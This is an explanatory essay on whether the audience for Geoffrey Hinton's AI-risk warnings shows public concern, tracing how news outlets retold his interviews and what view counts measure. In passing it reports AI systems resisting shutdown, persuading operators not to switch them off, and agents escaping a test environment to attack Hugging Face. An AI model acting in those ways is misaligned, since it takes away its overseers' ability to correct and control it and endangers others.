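# Public attention to AI risk as evidence of public concern

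## What the warnings were and what attention can mean

Since 2023, several of the scientists whose research made modern artificial intelligence (AI) possible have warned the public that the technology could do great harm and even end human life. Their interviews have reached audiences in the millions. The public may well share the scientists' worry, but a large audience is not necessarily evidence that it does.

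Some warnings are about familiar harms, such as lost jobs, fraud and cyberattacks. Others are about existential risk, the danger that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A person can worry about losing her job to AI and still think talk of extinction is absurd, so it matters which danger a piece of evidence is about.

### Hinton, Bengio and their claims

The best known of these scientists is Geoffrey Hinton, a British computer scientist and professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, whom the press calls the "godfather of AI". He began working on neural networks as a graduate student at Edinburgh in 1972, according to *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023). A neural network is a program made of many simple, connected units. It learns by strengthening the connections that led to a right answer and weakening those that led to a wrong one.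 In a WBUR radio interview, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), Hinton recalled that most AI researchers at the time thought the approach was nonsense and expected intelligence to come from logic.

In 2012, Hinton and two students built a network that could identify objects in pictures, according to a profile in Fortune. Google bought their company for $44 million the next year, and he worked there until 2023. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

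Hinton became widely known outside his field when he left Google. In an interview that the New York Times published on 1 May 2023, he said he had left so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He responded to the article the same day in a post that appears in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023). He denied that he had left to criticise Google, which he thought had behaved responsibly, and said he had wanted to talk about the dangers without considering the effect on his employer. The interview also led to headlines saying that he regretted his life's work, though his statements on that point vary. In CBS News' *“Godfather of Artificial Intelligence” Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), he said he had no regrets, because of AI's potential for good. Three years later he told the Guardian that people might have been better off never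 developing AI.

Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes Hinton's remarks on the podcast The Diary of a CEO, where he attributed "most of the risks and all of the short-term risks" to people misusing AI. He attributed the rest to AI systems that become more intelligent than humans and find that they do not need humans.

His argument about that second kind of risk starts with how neural networks are made. Engineers write only the learning rule, which uses large amounts of data to produce a network whose inner workings nobody understands well. On CBS he compared writing the rule to designing the principle of evolution. One copy of a network can also pass what it learns to all the others at once, while people have to teach each other slowly. He therefore expects machines to overtake human intelligence. A machine that did so could get rid of people if it saw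 them as an obstacle to its goals. He does not think an off switch would help much, because a system that had read everything ever written about persuasion could talk its operators out of using the switch. On CBS he presented all this as a possibility and added, "I'm not saying it will happen."

The number most often associated with Hinton is 10%. In September 2026 the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked him about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic and who put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports Hinton's answer that 10% did not seem unreasonable, that 1% would be a very foolish figure, and that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes his later explanation to the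 Guardian that he uses numbers to show that the risk is serious, since people would not board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. So he seems to use the 10% more to convey alarm than to measure the risk. His sense of the timing has changed more definitely, from 30 to 50 years, to 10 to 20, to ten years or less, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Business Insider.

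He has also predicted a smaller disaster, which he calls an AI "Chernobyl" and expects in 2026 or 2027. Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026), a Hungarian report, says this could be an attack that cuts off electricity or paralyses the financial system for a week. The world would recover from it, so a listener who remembers only this part of an interview remembers a warning about AI but not about extinction.

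Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, makes a similar case. He particularly emphasizes the risk from AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little supervision, because resisting shutdown can help a system achieve its goal. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a halt to developing more advanced systems. Hinton did not sign it, but in May both men signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

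### Hinton's main public appearances

- **1 May 2023.** The New York Times publishes the interview about his departure from Google.
- **8 October 2023.** CBS broadcasts his interview with Scott Pelley on its news programme 60 Minutes. The segment, which 60 Minutes' *AI “might take over” one day if it isn’t developed responsibly* (2023) still offers to subscribers, lasts 13 minutes.
- **8 October 2024.** He wins the Nobel Prize in Physics. In a telephone call that Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) transcribes, he turns within minutes to the "existential threat" of AI getting out of control.
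- **June 2025.** The Diary of a CEO, a podcast that Steven Bartlett hosts, releases a long interview with him.
- **20 January 2026.** BBC Newsnight, a current affairs programme, broadcasts a first interview.
- **9 September 2026.** He returns to Newsnight and has the exchange with Derbyshire about 10%.
- **October 2026.** The Guardian publishes the interview with the bus comparison. By 16 October, as Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports, he has also answered an attack on his predictions by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.
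- **Early November 2026.** The Guardian publishes a second interview, ahead of the screening of a documentary about Hinton and his former Google colleague Demis Hassabis.
- **Week of 16 November 2026.** He speaks to Channel 4 News, whose reporter gives her account in Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

The list leaves out many smaller appearances. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) describes Hinton's years since leaving Google as a campaign to convince governments, corporations and citizens. So AI risk gets some of its attention because a famous person has worked hard to attract it.

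### Six things that are easy to confuse

Suppose that Ruth watches all of a long interview with Hinton while she cooks. She enjoys it as she enjoys programmes about shipwrecks, and by the weekend she has forgotten most of it. Daniel has never watched such an interview, but his sister told him what Hinton believes and it frightened him. At the next election, he votes based on what the candidates promise to do about AI. These invented examples help to distinguish six terms.

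| Term | Meaning | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Time or notice that people give to a subject | More than an hour | None to any interview |
| Awareness | Having heard of a claim, whether or not one believes it | Yes | Yes, from his sister |
| Concern | Worry that a person reports when asked about a stated danger | Slight | Strong |
| Salience | How high an issue ranks among all issues | Near the bottom | First |
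| Support for a policy | Favouring a particular measure, such as compulsory safety tests | Probably, if someone asked her | Yes |
| Action | Doing something about the issue, such as voting or writing to a legislator | None | Votes on it |

The view count includes Ruth but leaves out Daniel. A million more viewers like Ruth would raise the count by a million while barely changing the level of concern, and the count would stay the same if there were a million more voters like Daniel, who could decide an election.

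People can be aware of a warning, pay close attention to it and be concerned about the risk, yet reject a good part of what they heard. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, is a real example. He went through the 60 Minutes transcript line by line and inserted his own objections. He concluded in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* that Hinton was wrong about some of the science and right about what is at stake.

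We also can't tell what people want done just from knowing that they are concerned. When the Nobel organisation's interviewer asked Hinton in 2024 what would allay his fears, he said everybody knows that the remedy for climate change is to stop burning carbon, but he had no such recipe for AI. The main step he could suggest was that governments make companies spend more on safety research. By autumn 2026 he wanted an independent authority, like the American drug regulator, to judge the evidence on each AI model before its release. If the most prominent person worried about AI took that long to settle on a specific measure, we can infer little from a survey answer of "very concerned" about which measures the respondent would back.

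The gap between concern and salience is harder to notice because it depends on the question asked. A respondent who is asked about human extinction after hearing it described may truthfully say that it worries her. If asked to name the most important problems facing her country, she may just as truthfully list prices, crime and hospitals. Only the second answer shows how she ranks AI against other issues that could affect her vote.

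Action looks like the firmest evidence of the six because it takes effort, but its motive is often unclear. Tom's Guide moves directly from Hinton's November interview to the success of American ballot measures against data centres, the large buildings that house AI computers, and says his sentiments match those of most voters. Some of those voters may have been thinking of the dangers Hinton described, and others of their electricity bills.

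### From "millions watched" to "the public is worried"

The day after the Newsnight interview, the British humour site The Poke shared the clip in which Derbyshire hears the 10% figure and says "Wow… oh my God". Its post, *Victoria Derbyshire’s eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026), said that her response "surely speaks for us all". Adding a viewing figure turns the same thought into an argument that millions watched, so the public is worried.

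Attention is some evidence of concern. People have plenty of other things to watch, so an hour spent on a warning is some sign of interest in the subject. Wide attention also makes wide awareness more likely, and people can't worry about a specific claim they haven't come across. But Hinton, who knows the size of his audiences, does not seem to conclude from it that the public is concerned. In a 2025 interview, he complained that "people haven't understood what's coming", according to CBS News' *“Godfather of AI” Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. In the Newsnight interview of January 2026, he was still saying that people do not take the dangers seriously enough, according to Newsbomb's *Ο «νονός της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης» αποκαλύπτει ότι φοβάται αυτό που δημιούργησε*.

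The argument holds only if the viewers are distinct people, resemble the public, watched because they were worried or became worried by watching, and stay worried.

Repeats and copies make the first doubtful. CBS ran an updated version of the 60 Minutes interview the year after the original, and the September Newsnight clip appeared inside articles on several sites as well as on the BBC's own account. Someone who met it in three places is still one person. The effect on the argument is easiest to see with invented numbers. Take a country of 250 million adults and an interview with 10 million views, and let each viewer account for two of them. The interview has then reached 5 million people, or 2% of adults. The share of the whole public that is worried is

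share worried = (0.02 × share of viewers worried) + (0.98 × share of non-viewers worried).

If 60% of the 2% who watched the interview and 40% of everyone else are worried, the national figure is 40.4%. Even if the interview caused the entire difference between the two groups, it raised the national figure by 0.4 percentage points. News stories about the interview would reach more people, but the view count doesn't include them, and it gives no information about the 98% who did not watch.

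Self-selection is a problem for the second assumption. This bias arises when people who watch, sign or attend already differ from those who do not. The Poke illustrated its claim about "us all" with seven social media posts it had picked, including several from journalists and one from a singer. The posts also differ in mood. One is plainly frightened, one jokes dryly about asking AI to solve global warming, and one is mainly angry at technology billionaires and their bunkers.

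People watch for many reasons, which a view count doesn't record. Marcus studied Hinton's interview in order to rebut it. The host of WBUR's programme admitted on air that she had "teased listeners about the end of humanity" and asked them to stay for it, which appealed to suspense as much as to fear. Some viewers were probably worried beforehand and reassured by Hinton's remarks about medicine. To show that watching causes worry, a researcher would have to know how worried the same people, or people like them, would have been if they hadn't watched.

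The fourth assumption is that past attention reflects current concern. A view count is a running total that can only grow, so it can't show worry falling, as a repeated survey question can. The total for the October 2023 interview still includes people who watched it that autumn and have not thought about AI since.

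## How an interview becomes many news stories

Many people probably learn of Hinton's warnings not from the full interviews but from a short clip or a news story, which may itself draw on another news story. Two cases from autumn 2026 show how this happens and how a warning can change as it is retold.

### From a resignation to a clip

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. He had previously worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes much of the thread. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that senior researchers choose sensible words for the press but express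 fear in private.

That is a claim about what his colleagues believe, but the Hindustan Times headline *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* presents it as Coxon's own prediction. He seems to share the fear, so the headline may not misrepresent him. However, people who read only the headline saw one man's forecast, which is different evidence from a report that many insiders hold a belief.

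Two colleagues soon backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." But according to The Journal's *Researcher quits leading AI company over fears technology could ‘kill us all’*, Hubinger also said that the risk from present models is low and that he worries about systems that improve themselves until they become superintelligent. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, also supported the thread but stressed that he was not writing for the company.

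The next day, on Newsnight, Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton whether he too put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10%. The figure was Hubinger's, but 凤凰网 credited it to Coxon, which is easy to do because his resignation was the news. The long extracts from Coxon's thread in International Business Times Australia contain no percentage.

In NDTV Profit's account, Hinton began by saying that people had never created beings that might soon be smarter than themselves, that we don't know what will happen and that we should be cautious. He said "nobody knows how to estimate it", but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". When Derbyshire repeated the number, Hinton said yes.

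The text of Newsnight's post on X starts with Derbyshire repeating the number, then gives Hinton's "Yes" and her shocked reply. It leaves out his remark that nobody can estimate the risk. People who played the video may have heard more of his answer, because one post The Poke collected directs readers to the 41-second mark for Derbyshire's reaction. The writer of another post remarks that news anchors are "breaking character". Both writers found Derbyshire's surprise at least as interesting as Hinton's argument.

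The written stories changed his answer in several ways. NDTV's opening sentence has him calling a prediction of *more than* 10% not unreasonable, though the story quotes him accurately further down. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026) goes further, saying that Hinton has "endorsed a grim outlook" and told the BBC that the probability is over 10%. Several paragraphs later, it quotes his actual answer, including his remark that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. 凤凰网, which took the story from Business Insider, also kept that remark, but its headline has Hinton saying that a 10% chance of wiping out humanity is not alarmism.

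Hinton presented the 10% figure as a guess. The articles included his uncertainty, but the headlines left it out, so a reader who saw only the headlines could easily take the figure for a finding.

Some stories also left out his reluctance to describe how AI could end humanity. When Derbyshire asked how AI could kill everyone, he first said that there were so many ways that it wasn't worth speculating, according to the transcript in The Poke. He mentioned viruses and cyberattacks only after she asked for an example. NDTV and NDTV Profit omit his first reply, which makes him seem readier to list disasters than he was. NDTV Profit and The News International also omit his conclusion that people have to design AI so that it won't want to get rid of them, though NDTV includes it.

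### One Guardian interview in several countries

The Guardian published its second autumn interview with Hinton on 3 November, according to Sina News' *“AI教父”最新警告* (2026). The Greek site iefimerida had published a version by 12:12 the next day, and outlets in Romania, Hungary, Bulgaria, Lebanon, India and the United States also retold it.

*„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, from Romania's Știrile ProTV, is one of the fullest versions. In it, Hinton says that he is not a doomer and that AI could bring a wonderful future, though people might have been better off never developing it. If they fail to manage the risks, he expects mass unemployment, a huge gap between rich and poor and a society torn apart. He predicts the "Chernobyl" event, says he does not trust OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, at all, and supports compulsory testing of the most advanced models. The table compares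 how six outlets treated four of his remarks, including the Romanian agency Mediafax, the Hungarian site 444 and NDTV, in *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*.

| Outlet | People "might" have been better off without AI | A "Chernobyl" this year or next | Who would then take notice | "We're still in control" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Știrile ProTV | Kept | Kept | World leaders other than Trump | Left out |
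| iefimerida | Kept | Kept | World leaders other than Trump | Left out |
| 444 | Kept | Kept, with a worldwide blackout | World leaders other than Trump | Left out |
| Mediafax | Kept | Kept | "Them", unexplained | Left out |
| NDTV | "Might" dropped | Kept | World leaders other than Trump | Kept |
| Tom's Guide | Kept in the text, dropped from the headline | Left out | Left out | Kept |

Mediafax's omission matters most for the question of public concern. Hinton said that a disaster would make "them" take notice, and when the Guardian asked whom he meant, he said world leaders other than Trump. Without that answer, "them" seems to refer to people in general, so his complaint about politicians reads as one about an inattentive public.

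Some headlines also made the prediction more precise or more frightening. Lebanon 24's *أحد آباء الذكاء الاصطناعي يتوقع كارثة كبرى.. ماذا سيحدث خلال 2027؟* asks what will happen during 2027, though Hinton had said this year or next. In Bulgaria, Standart's *Баща на изкуствения интелект видя апокалипсис* says that the father of AI "saw apocalypse". The article itself, which came via the broadcaster bTV, says that he is not a pessimist and that the world could recover from the event he has in mind. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* keeps Hinton's "might" but adds that he is "saying what we've all been thinking", a claim about everyone else that an interview with one man can't support.

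Not every retelling made him sound more alarming. All six outlets in the table reported that he does not consider himself a doomer or a pessimist. Tom's Guide left out his most dramatic prediction and ended with his hope that people can still act in time.

Outlets also added material from other sources. Mediafax followed the interview with two warnings from other people in the AI industry, including a September call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development. Tom's Guide combined the Guardian interview with Hinton's remarks to the Financial Times, CNN and a podcast. Either article would give readers the impression that there had been several new warnings, although the interview was the only new event.

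### Errors about Hinton's career

Some mistakes concern the speaker's background rather than the warning itself. Afifi-Sabet wrote in *Quote of the day by legendary computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton*, a TechRadar item from September 2026, that the Nobel Prize recognised Hinton's efforts in the 1960s and that he spent time at DeepMind before leaving in 2023. Hinton was 78 in November 2026, so he was at most 22 when the 1960s ended. CBS News dates the work behind the prize to 1986, and WBUR reports that he spent his Google years in its deep-learning team. Google owns DeepMind, which may explain the second mistake. Writers can easily introduce such errors when they add background to a quotation, and later writers who trust the article may repeat them.

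A repeated error can help show where a story came from. Știrile ProTV and iefimerida both state that Hinton has worked in AI for about 44 years and that he originated the concept of the neural network in the 1970s. The dates conflict, since 44 years before 2026 is 1982. Neural networks were also already a field of research when he took them up. Two newsrooms are unlikely to have combined these claims independently, so they probably had a common source, either the Guardian article or a summary of it.

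### Three theories of how a warning spreads

Agenda-setting is the theory that news coverage influences which subjects people consider important, more than what they think about those subjects. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced it in 1972 with a study of the 1968 American presidential election. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues the government should concentrate on, and measured how much coverage each issue received in the newspapers, magazines and television news that served the town. The voters' ranking of the issues was almost identical to the ranking by coverage, with a correlation above 0.9. The correlation could not show whether the coverage had influenced voters or the reverse. Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder later tested this in experiments with edited television broadcasts, and found that viewers gave more importance to the problems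 they had seen more about.

Applied to AI, the theory predicts that if the news in one country featured AI danger prominently for weeks, people there would rank it higher among national problems, even if they thought Hinton was wrong. The November case fits this poorly because the stories appeared in different countries and languages. A reader in Athens who saw the iefimerida version probably didn't see the one in Mediafax, so the public in each country may have seen only one or two of the stories. The September case fits poorly for a different reason, which is that Coxon published his thread without an editor and the newsrooms followed him.

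In *Personal Influence* (1955), Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld studied how friends influence one another, using interviews with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois. Interviewers asked the women who had influenced their decisions on shopping, fashion, films and public affairs, then tried to interview the people they named. Katz and Lazarsfeld concluded that ideas often travel in two steps, from the media to "opinion leaders", who follow a subject more closely than most, and from them to the people around them. Opinion leaders were usually similar in social standing to the people they influenced, and a woman whom others consulted about films might have no influence on politics.

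Daniel, the invented voter who learned of Hinton's views from his sister, is an example of this two-step flow. The theory predicts that his reaction depends on how much he trusts her and what she adds to the warning, neither of which is recorded in view counts or newspaper archives. The people who shared the Newsnight clip with their own comments resemble opinion leaders, although many of their followers have presumably never met them. Much of the traced route doesn't fit this pattern, however. X delivered Coxon's words directly to a mass audience. The Guardian interview reached readers of the Bulgarian paper Standart through two newsrooms, bTV's and then Standart's own, rather than through friends or relatives. Conversations between friends may have mattered more, but the news stories don't record them.

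Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed the social amplification of risk in 1988 to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause great public alarm, while some serious ones attract little notice. In their account, information about a hazard passes through "stations", such as scientists, news organisations, campaign groups and personal networks, and each station can strengthen or weaken it. The effect depends on how much information there is, how far experts dispute it, how dramatic it is and what its words call to mind. The public response can then affect, for example, regulation or trust in related technologies.

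The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, is a standard example of such effects. It caused no immediate deaths but did lasting damage to the whole nuclear industry. In the Guardian interview, Hinton compared the accident with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

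This theory describes the two cases better than the other two theories do. Derbyshire's reaction made a tentative estimate dramatic, the word "Chernobyl" has strong associations, and Mediafax added other people's warnings. The theory also allows for weakening, as when Tom's Guide left Chernobyl out. But amplification implies an original level to compare with. After an accident, researchers can compare the public response with the number of deaths. Nobody can do that for human extinction, so the two cases can show that an outlet exaggerated Hinton's statement but not that it exaggerated the risk. Since every station may either strengthen or weaken the message, the theory can also fit almost any outcome afterwards, but it would not have predicted which of Hinton's sentences would disappear.

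### How many signs of concern twenty stories are

Suppose a researcher finds twenty news stories about one Hinton interview. They all report one person's statement, so counting them as twenty signs of concern would count that statement twenty times. The stories do provide some further information, because twenty editors decided their readers would be interested. But editors watch what other outlets publish, so those decisions are not independent either.

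Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, which arises when they interview several people from the same household:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of stories and r is the correlation between them, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they duplicate each other. With twenty stories and an r of 0.8, the effective number of independent stories is about 1.2. With an r of 0.3, it is about 3. These values of r are invented, but they show how little independent evidence many related stories can provide. Even that evidence is about what editors expect to interest readers, which is different from what readers fear.

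A more careful count would therefore group stories by the statement they repeat, and record who made each statement, before adding up coverage over time. Kennedy reported the "Chernobyl" warning again on 20 November from a separate interview, so that was a new statement, but by a scientist who had already been counted.

The September case involves more people, and they were responding to one another. Hubinger answered Coxon, and Derbyshire then asked Hinton about Hubinger's figure. Each man may have held his view long before that week, but Hinton might have named a different number, or none, if Derbyshire had asked without suggesting one.

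Tracing stories this way can establish the route from Coxon's thread to a BBC studio and then to a Chinese news site, but not how many people a warning reached or persuaded along the way. The Journal counted more than 65 million views of Coxon's post. Neither that number nor the route shows how many people went on to read about Hinton's answer, or how many reached the paragraph where he said that nobody knows.

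## What viewing figures count

Video, podcast and television companies count different things, and both YouTube and Spotify changed their definitions in the summer of 2026. The Journal's count of 65 million views for Coxon's post may therefore not be directly comparable with the 12 million views that one website gives for Hinton's interview on The Diary of a CEO, or with the nearly 10 million viewers of his 60 Minutes appearance.

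### Views on YouTube

The number under a YouTube video is a count of plays. Until August 2026, a play counted only if it was started by a person, rather than an automated program, and lasted for some minimum time. PPC Land, a trade news site about online advertising, reports that YouTube never published the minimum. The often-cited figure of 30 seconds comes from the rules for advertisements.

YouTube (2026) dropped the minimum viewing time on 24 August. A play now counts from its first frame, even if the video started automatically because someone's cursor was resting on its thumbnail on the home page. YouTube kept the stricter measure as the "engaged view", which requires a person to click on the video or watch past its first few seconds.

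YouTube did not recalculate old totals, according to PPC Land, so the count for an older video now mixes two kinds of view. YouTube would have counted the first seven months of views on a copy of Hinton's January 2026 Newsnight interview under the old rule, and all the views on a copy of the September interview under the looser one. The September copy could therefore have more views even if the public was no more interested than in January. A channel's owner can make a fairer comparison using the engaged views in YouTube's analytics, but the public count doesn't show these separately.

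YouTube also discards some suspicious plays, and its *How engagement metrics are counted* gives the example of one person running the same video on several devices or in several browser tabs. The total is still not a number of people, since someone who watches an interview in June and again in August can add two views. Plays can also count towards the public total when a channel pays to show its video as an advertisement that people cannot skip, although those people were waiting for something else.

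### Podcast plays and downloads

Many people hear long interviews in a podcast app. The app can record whether someone pressed play, but the company that stores the audio file often knows only that a device requested it. IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for online advertising, explains in *Podcast Measurement Guidance & Compliance* that it chose the word "download" because "listen" would imply that somebody had heard the episode. A request becomes a download once the device has received one minute of content, according to IAB UK, and a repeat request within 24 hours counts as a duplicate. A phone that fetches new episodes automatically can therefore add a download for each one, even if its owner never opens them.

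The apps also count plays differently. In Apple's *Analytics*, a play is anything longer than zero seconds. Since 11 June 2026, Spotify has required thirty seconds, which it says filters out accidental starts (*Bringing deeper insight to know and grow your audience*, 2026). Ten weeks later, YouTube loosened its rule for counting views.

Apple also reports "engaged listeners", who have heard at least 20 minutes or 40% of an episode. Someone who heard only 20 minutes of a 90-minute interview would count as engaged, despite missing more than three quarters of it.

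### The television audience for 60 Minutes

Television companies usually report an average audience. OzTAM's *Terms and definitions*, from the Australian ratings body, defines it as the average number of people watching in each minute, and CIMM's *Average Audience Rating* (2012) describes the American company Nielsen's measure in the same way:

average audience = (viewers in minute 1 + viewers in minute 2 + … + viewers in the last minute) / number of minutes

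If 10 million people watch the first half of a programme and a different 10 million watch the second half, the average audience is 10 million, although 20 million people saw some of it.

The TV Ratings Guide's *Sunday TV Ratings 10/8/23* (2023) gives 9.68 million viewers for the 60 Minutes edition of 8 October 2023, which included Hinton. The TV Ratings Guide is a hobby site, but its figure is probably about right, because TVLine's *Ratings* gives an early Nielsen figure of 9.4 million for the same broadcast. TVLine warns that these early figures leave out people who watch later on a recorder or a streaming service.

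These figures give little evidence of interest in Hinton. Fortune (2023) reported that 60 Minutes had averaged close to nine million viewers a week in the previous season, so his edition did only slightly better than usual. CBS also showed it straight after an American football game whose last stretch drew 23 million viewers. The next week's edition, which did not follow a second game, had 7.3 million, according to Adweek, despite an interview with President Biden about the new war in Gaza. Football seems a more likely reason for the difference than greater public interest in AI.

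The Nielsen rating is also an average for the whole programme, so it doesn't show how many people watched Hinton's segment, which took up 13 minutes of a slot of about 90. CBS's *Episode Guide* lists the segment first, followed by General Mark Milley, the sports agent Rich Paul and 3D printing. Because it came first, it may have kept more of the football audience than the later items did.

### Why the figures cannot be added up

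| Figure | What adds to it | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube view before 24 August 2026 | A play that a person started | Never published |
| YouTube view since then | Any play, including one that starts by itself | None |
| Spotify podcast play since 11 June 2026 | Someone playing an episode | 30 seconds |
| Apple podcast play | Someone playing an episode | Anything above zero |
| Podcast download | A device receiving the file | One minute of content |
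| Average television audience | Each minute that a person watches | None, but shorter viewing adds less |

Suppose that Ruth, the invented viewer who watched Hinton while cooking, had turned on 60 Minutes only for his 13 minutes. She would add about a seventh of a viewer to the average audience. If her phone had also downloaded the audio of the later podcast and she had watched the video on YouTube in two sittings, she could add one download and two views. The three figures would total slightly more than three for one person, or slightly more than two if she had watched the video without a break.

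Adding up views across different videos can also count the same person more than once. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, a video creator's response to an attempt to rank AI safety channels, notes that people who watch AI safety videos on YouTube tend to subscribe to several of these channels. Ten channels with a million views each might therefore have far fewer than ten million viewers between them.

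### The Diary of a CEO interview

Two unofficial web pages give dated view counts for Hinton's June 2025 interview, and both counts remain unconfirmed. A mirror of the interview's YouTube page (The Diary Of A CEO, 2025) showed 9.21 million views and 208,303 likes on 27 August 2025. Podex's summary, *Godfather of AI*, listed 12.0 million views for the interview on 18 May 2026.

If both counts are right, the video gained about 128,000 views a day in its first ten weeks and about 11,000 a day over the following nine months, so three quarters of the total came from the summer of its release. Someone who cited the 12 million in May 2026 as a sign of current interest would mostly have been citing interest from the year before. Both counts predate YouTube's change of definition, so that change did not cause the slowdown.

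### What the makers of the AI 2027 video know

YouTube gives a channel's owner more information than the public sees, and 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, has published much of what it received. In 2025 it released a video about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years, and expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. The table gives its figures for that video and its next one, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. 80,000 Hours dated the view counts to December 2024, but it must have meant December 2025, because it only started making these videos in 2025.

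| | AI 2027 video | Grok video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| Likes as a share of views | 4% | 5.7% |
| Comments as a share of views | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The first two rows give the average time per view. For the AI 2027 video it is

1.4 million hours × 60 / 8.9 million views = 9.4 minutes.

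The viewing time of 9.4 minutes is 29% of the first video, so that video must last a little over half an hour. The viewing time for the Grok video works out to 9.3 minutes, which is almost the same, so its higher percentage only reflects its shorter length.

The same average can also come from very different audiences. Most people may have watched for about nine minutes, or a quarter may have watched to the end while the rest left after less than two minutes. In the first case hardly anyone saw how the scenario ends, and in the second more than two million views lasted until the end. The same calculation will probably give a lower result for a video from after August 2026, because the new public view count includes people who left after a single frame.

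The likes and comments are engagement, meaning reactions that the platform records, and they come from a small minority of viewers. 80,000 Hours says that 97.3% of the ratings were likes, which implies about 10,000 dislikes alongside the 363,000 likes, so around 96% of views led to neither a like nor a dislike. A like also doesn't mean that the viewer was worried. The comment count includes praise for the lighting and camera work, as well as comments that accused the makers of fear-mongering or called the scenario too speculative.

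80,000 Hours says it has no good data on who watched its videos or whether watching changed anyone's behaviour. It guesses that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. That hundredfold range suggests how little even a channel's owner can learn from its view count and watch time.

### Viewer-minutes and their critics

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, who help to fund AI safety projects, wanted to know which YouTube channels do the most good for the money. In Abramovitch and Chen's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, they start from the viewer-minute, one minute of a video that one person watches, and then adjust the total for quality:

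quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the time people spent watching. When a creator did not supply real data, Abramovitch assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video.

Qa is the quality of the audience. A random person scores 1, and people with more influence or resources score higher. Most audiences should score between 1 and 10, but an audience of only the American president might score a billion.

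Qf measures how well a video conveys its message and how important that message is. Abramovitch sets it by comparing the video with an average one by Robert Miles, an early maker of videos about AI safety. If he would exchange four minutes of the video for one minute of an average Miles video, its Qf is a quarter.

Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely a video's message matches the one the person doing the calculation wants people to hear. Someone who wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety might give 0.5 to a video that calls for a pause in AI development and −1 to one that calls for faster development.

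Dividing quality-adjusted viewer-minutes by production cost gives a figure that funders can compare. Abramovitch found that good channels produce about 150 to 300 of these minutes per dollar. Paying people the average world income to watch would buy about 10 unadjusted viewer-minutes per dollar.

The three weights are subjective, particularly Qm, as Abramovitch says, and he invites readers to put their own values into his spreadsheet. Subjective weights may be reasonable for a funder with definite aims, but they would distort a measure of public attention. An opinion poll counts all adults equally, so for a comparable measure Qa would have to be 1 for every adult. Qm is even less suitable, because an hour spent watching a cheerful video about AI is still an hour of attention to AI.

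A creator whose podcast and TikTok clips appeared in the ranking commented on the post, objecting, among other things, that it was unfair to score Miles's audience 12 and the audience of Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers, 4. Abramovitch had rated Miles's audience highly because people kept naming Miles when he asked about AI safety communicators. The creator replied that people thought of Miles first mainly because Miles had started first.

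Some of his objections were about the data. He said Abramovitch had underestimated the viewing time of his TikTok clips by a factor of ten. Another entry listed 17 million views for a podcast by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about risks from technology. That figure was the total for the institute's whole channel, including popular short films, and the podcast itself had closer to one million.

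He also pointed out that some podcasts on the list had paid for views. He suggested detecting this by comparing likes with views, because people who are shown a video as an advertisement rarely like it. A podcast with 20,000 views and 50 likes has a ratio of 0.25%, which he considered at least twenty times too low for a video that wasn't advertised. Hinton's Diary of a CEO interview had a ratio of 2.3% in August 2025, so it shows no obvious sign of heavy paid promotion, though the ratio can't rule it out.

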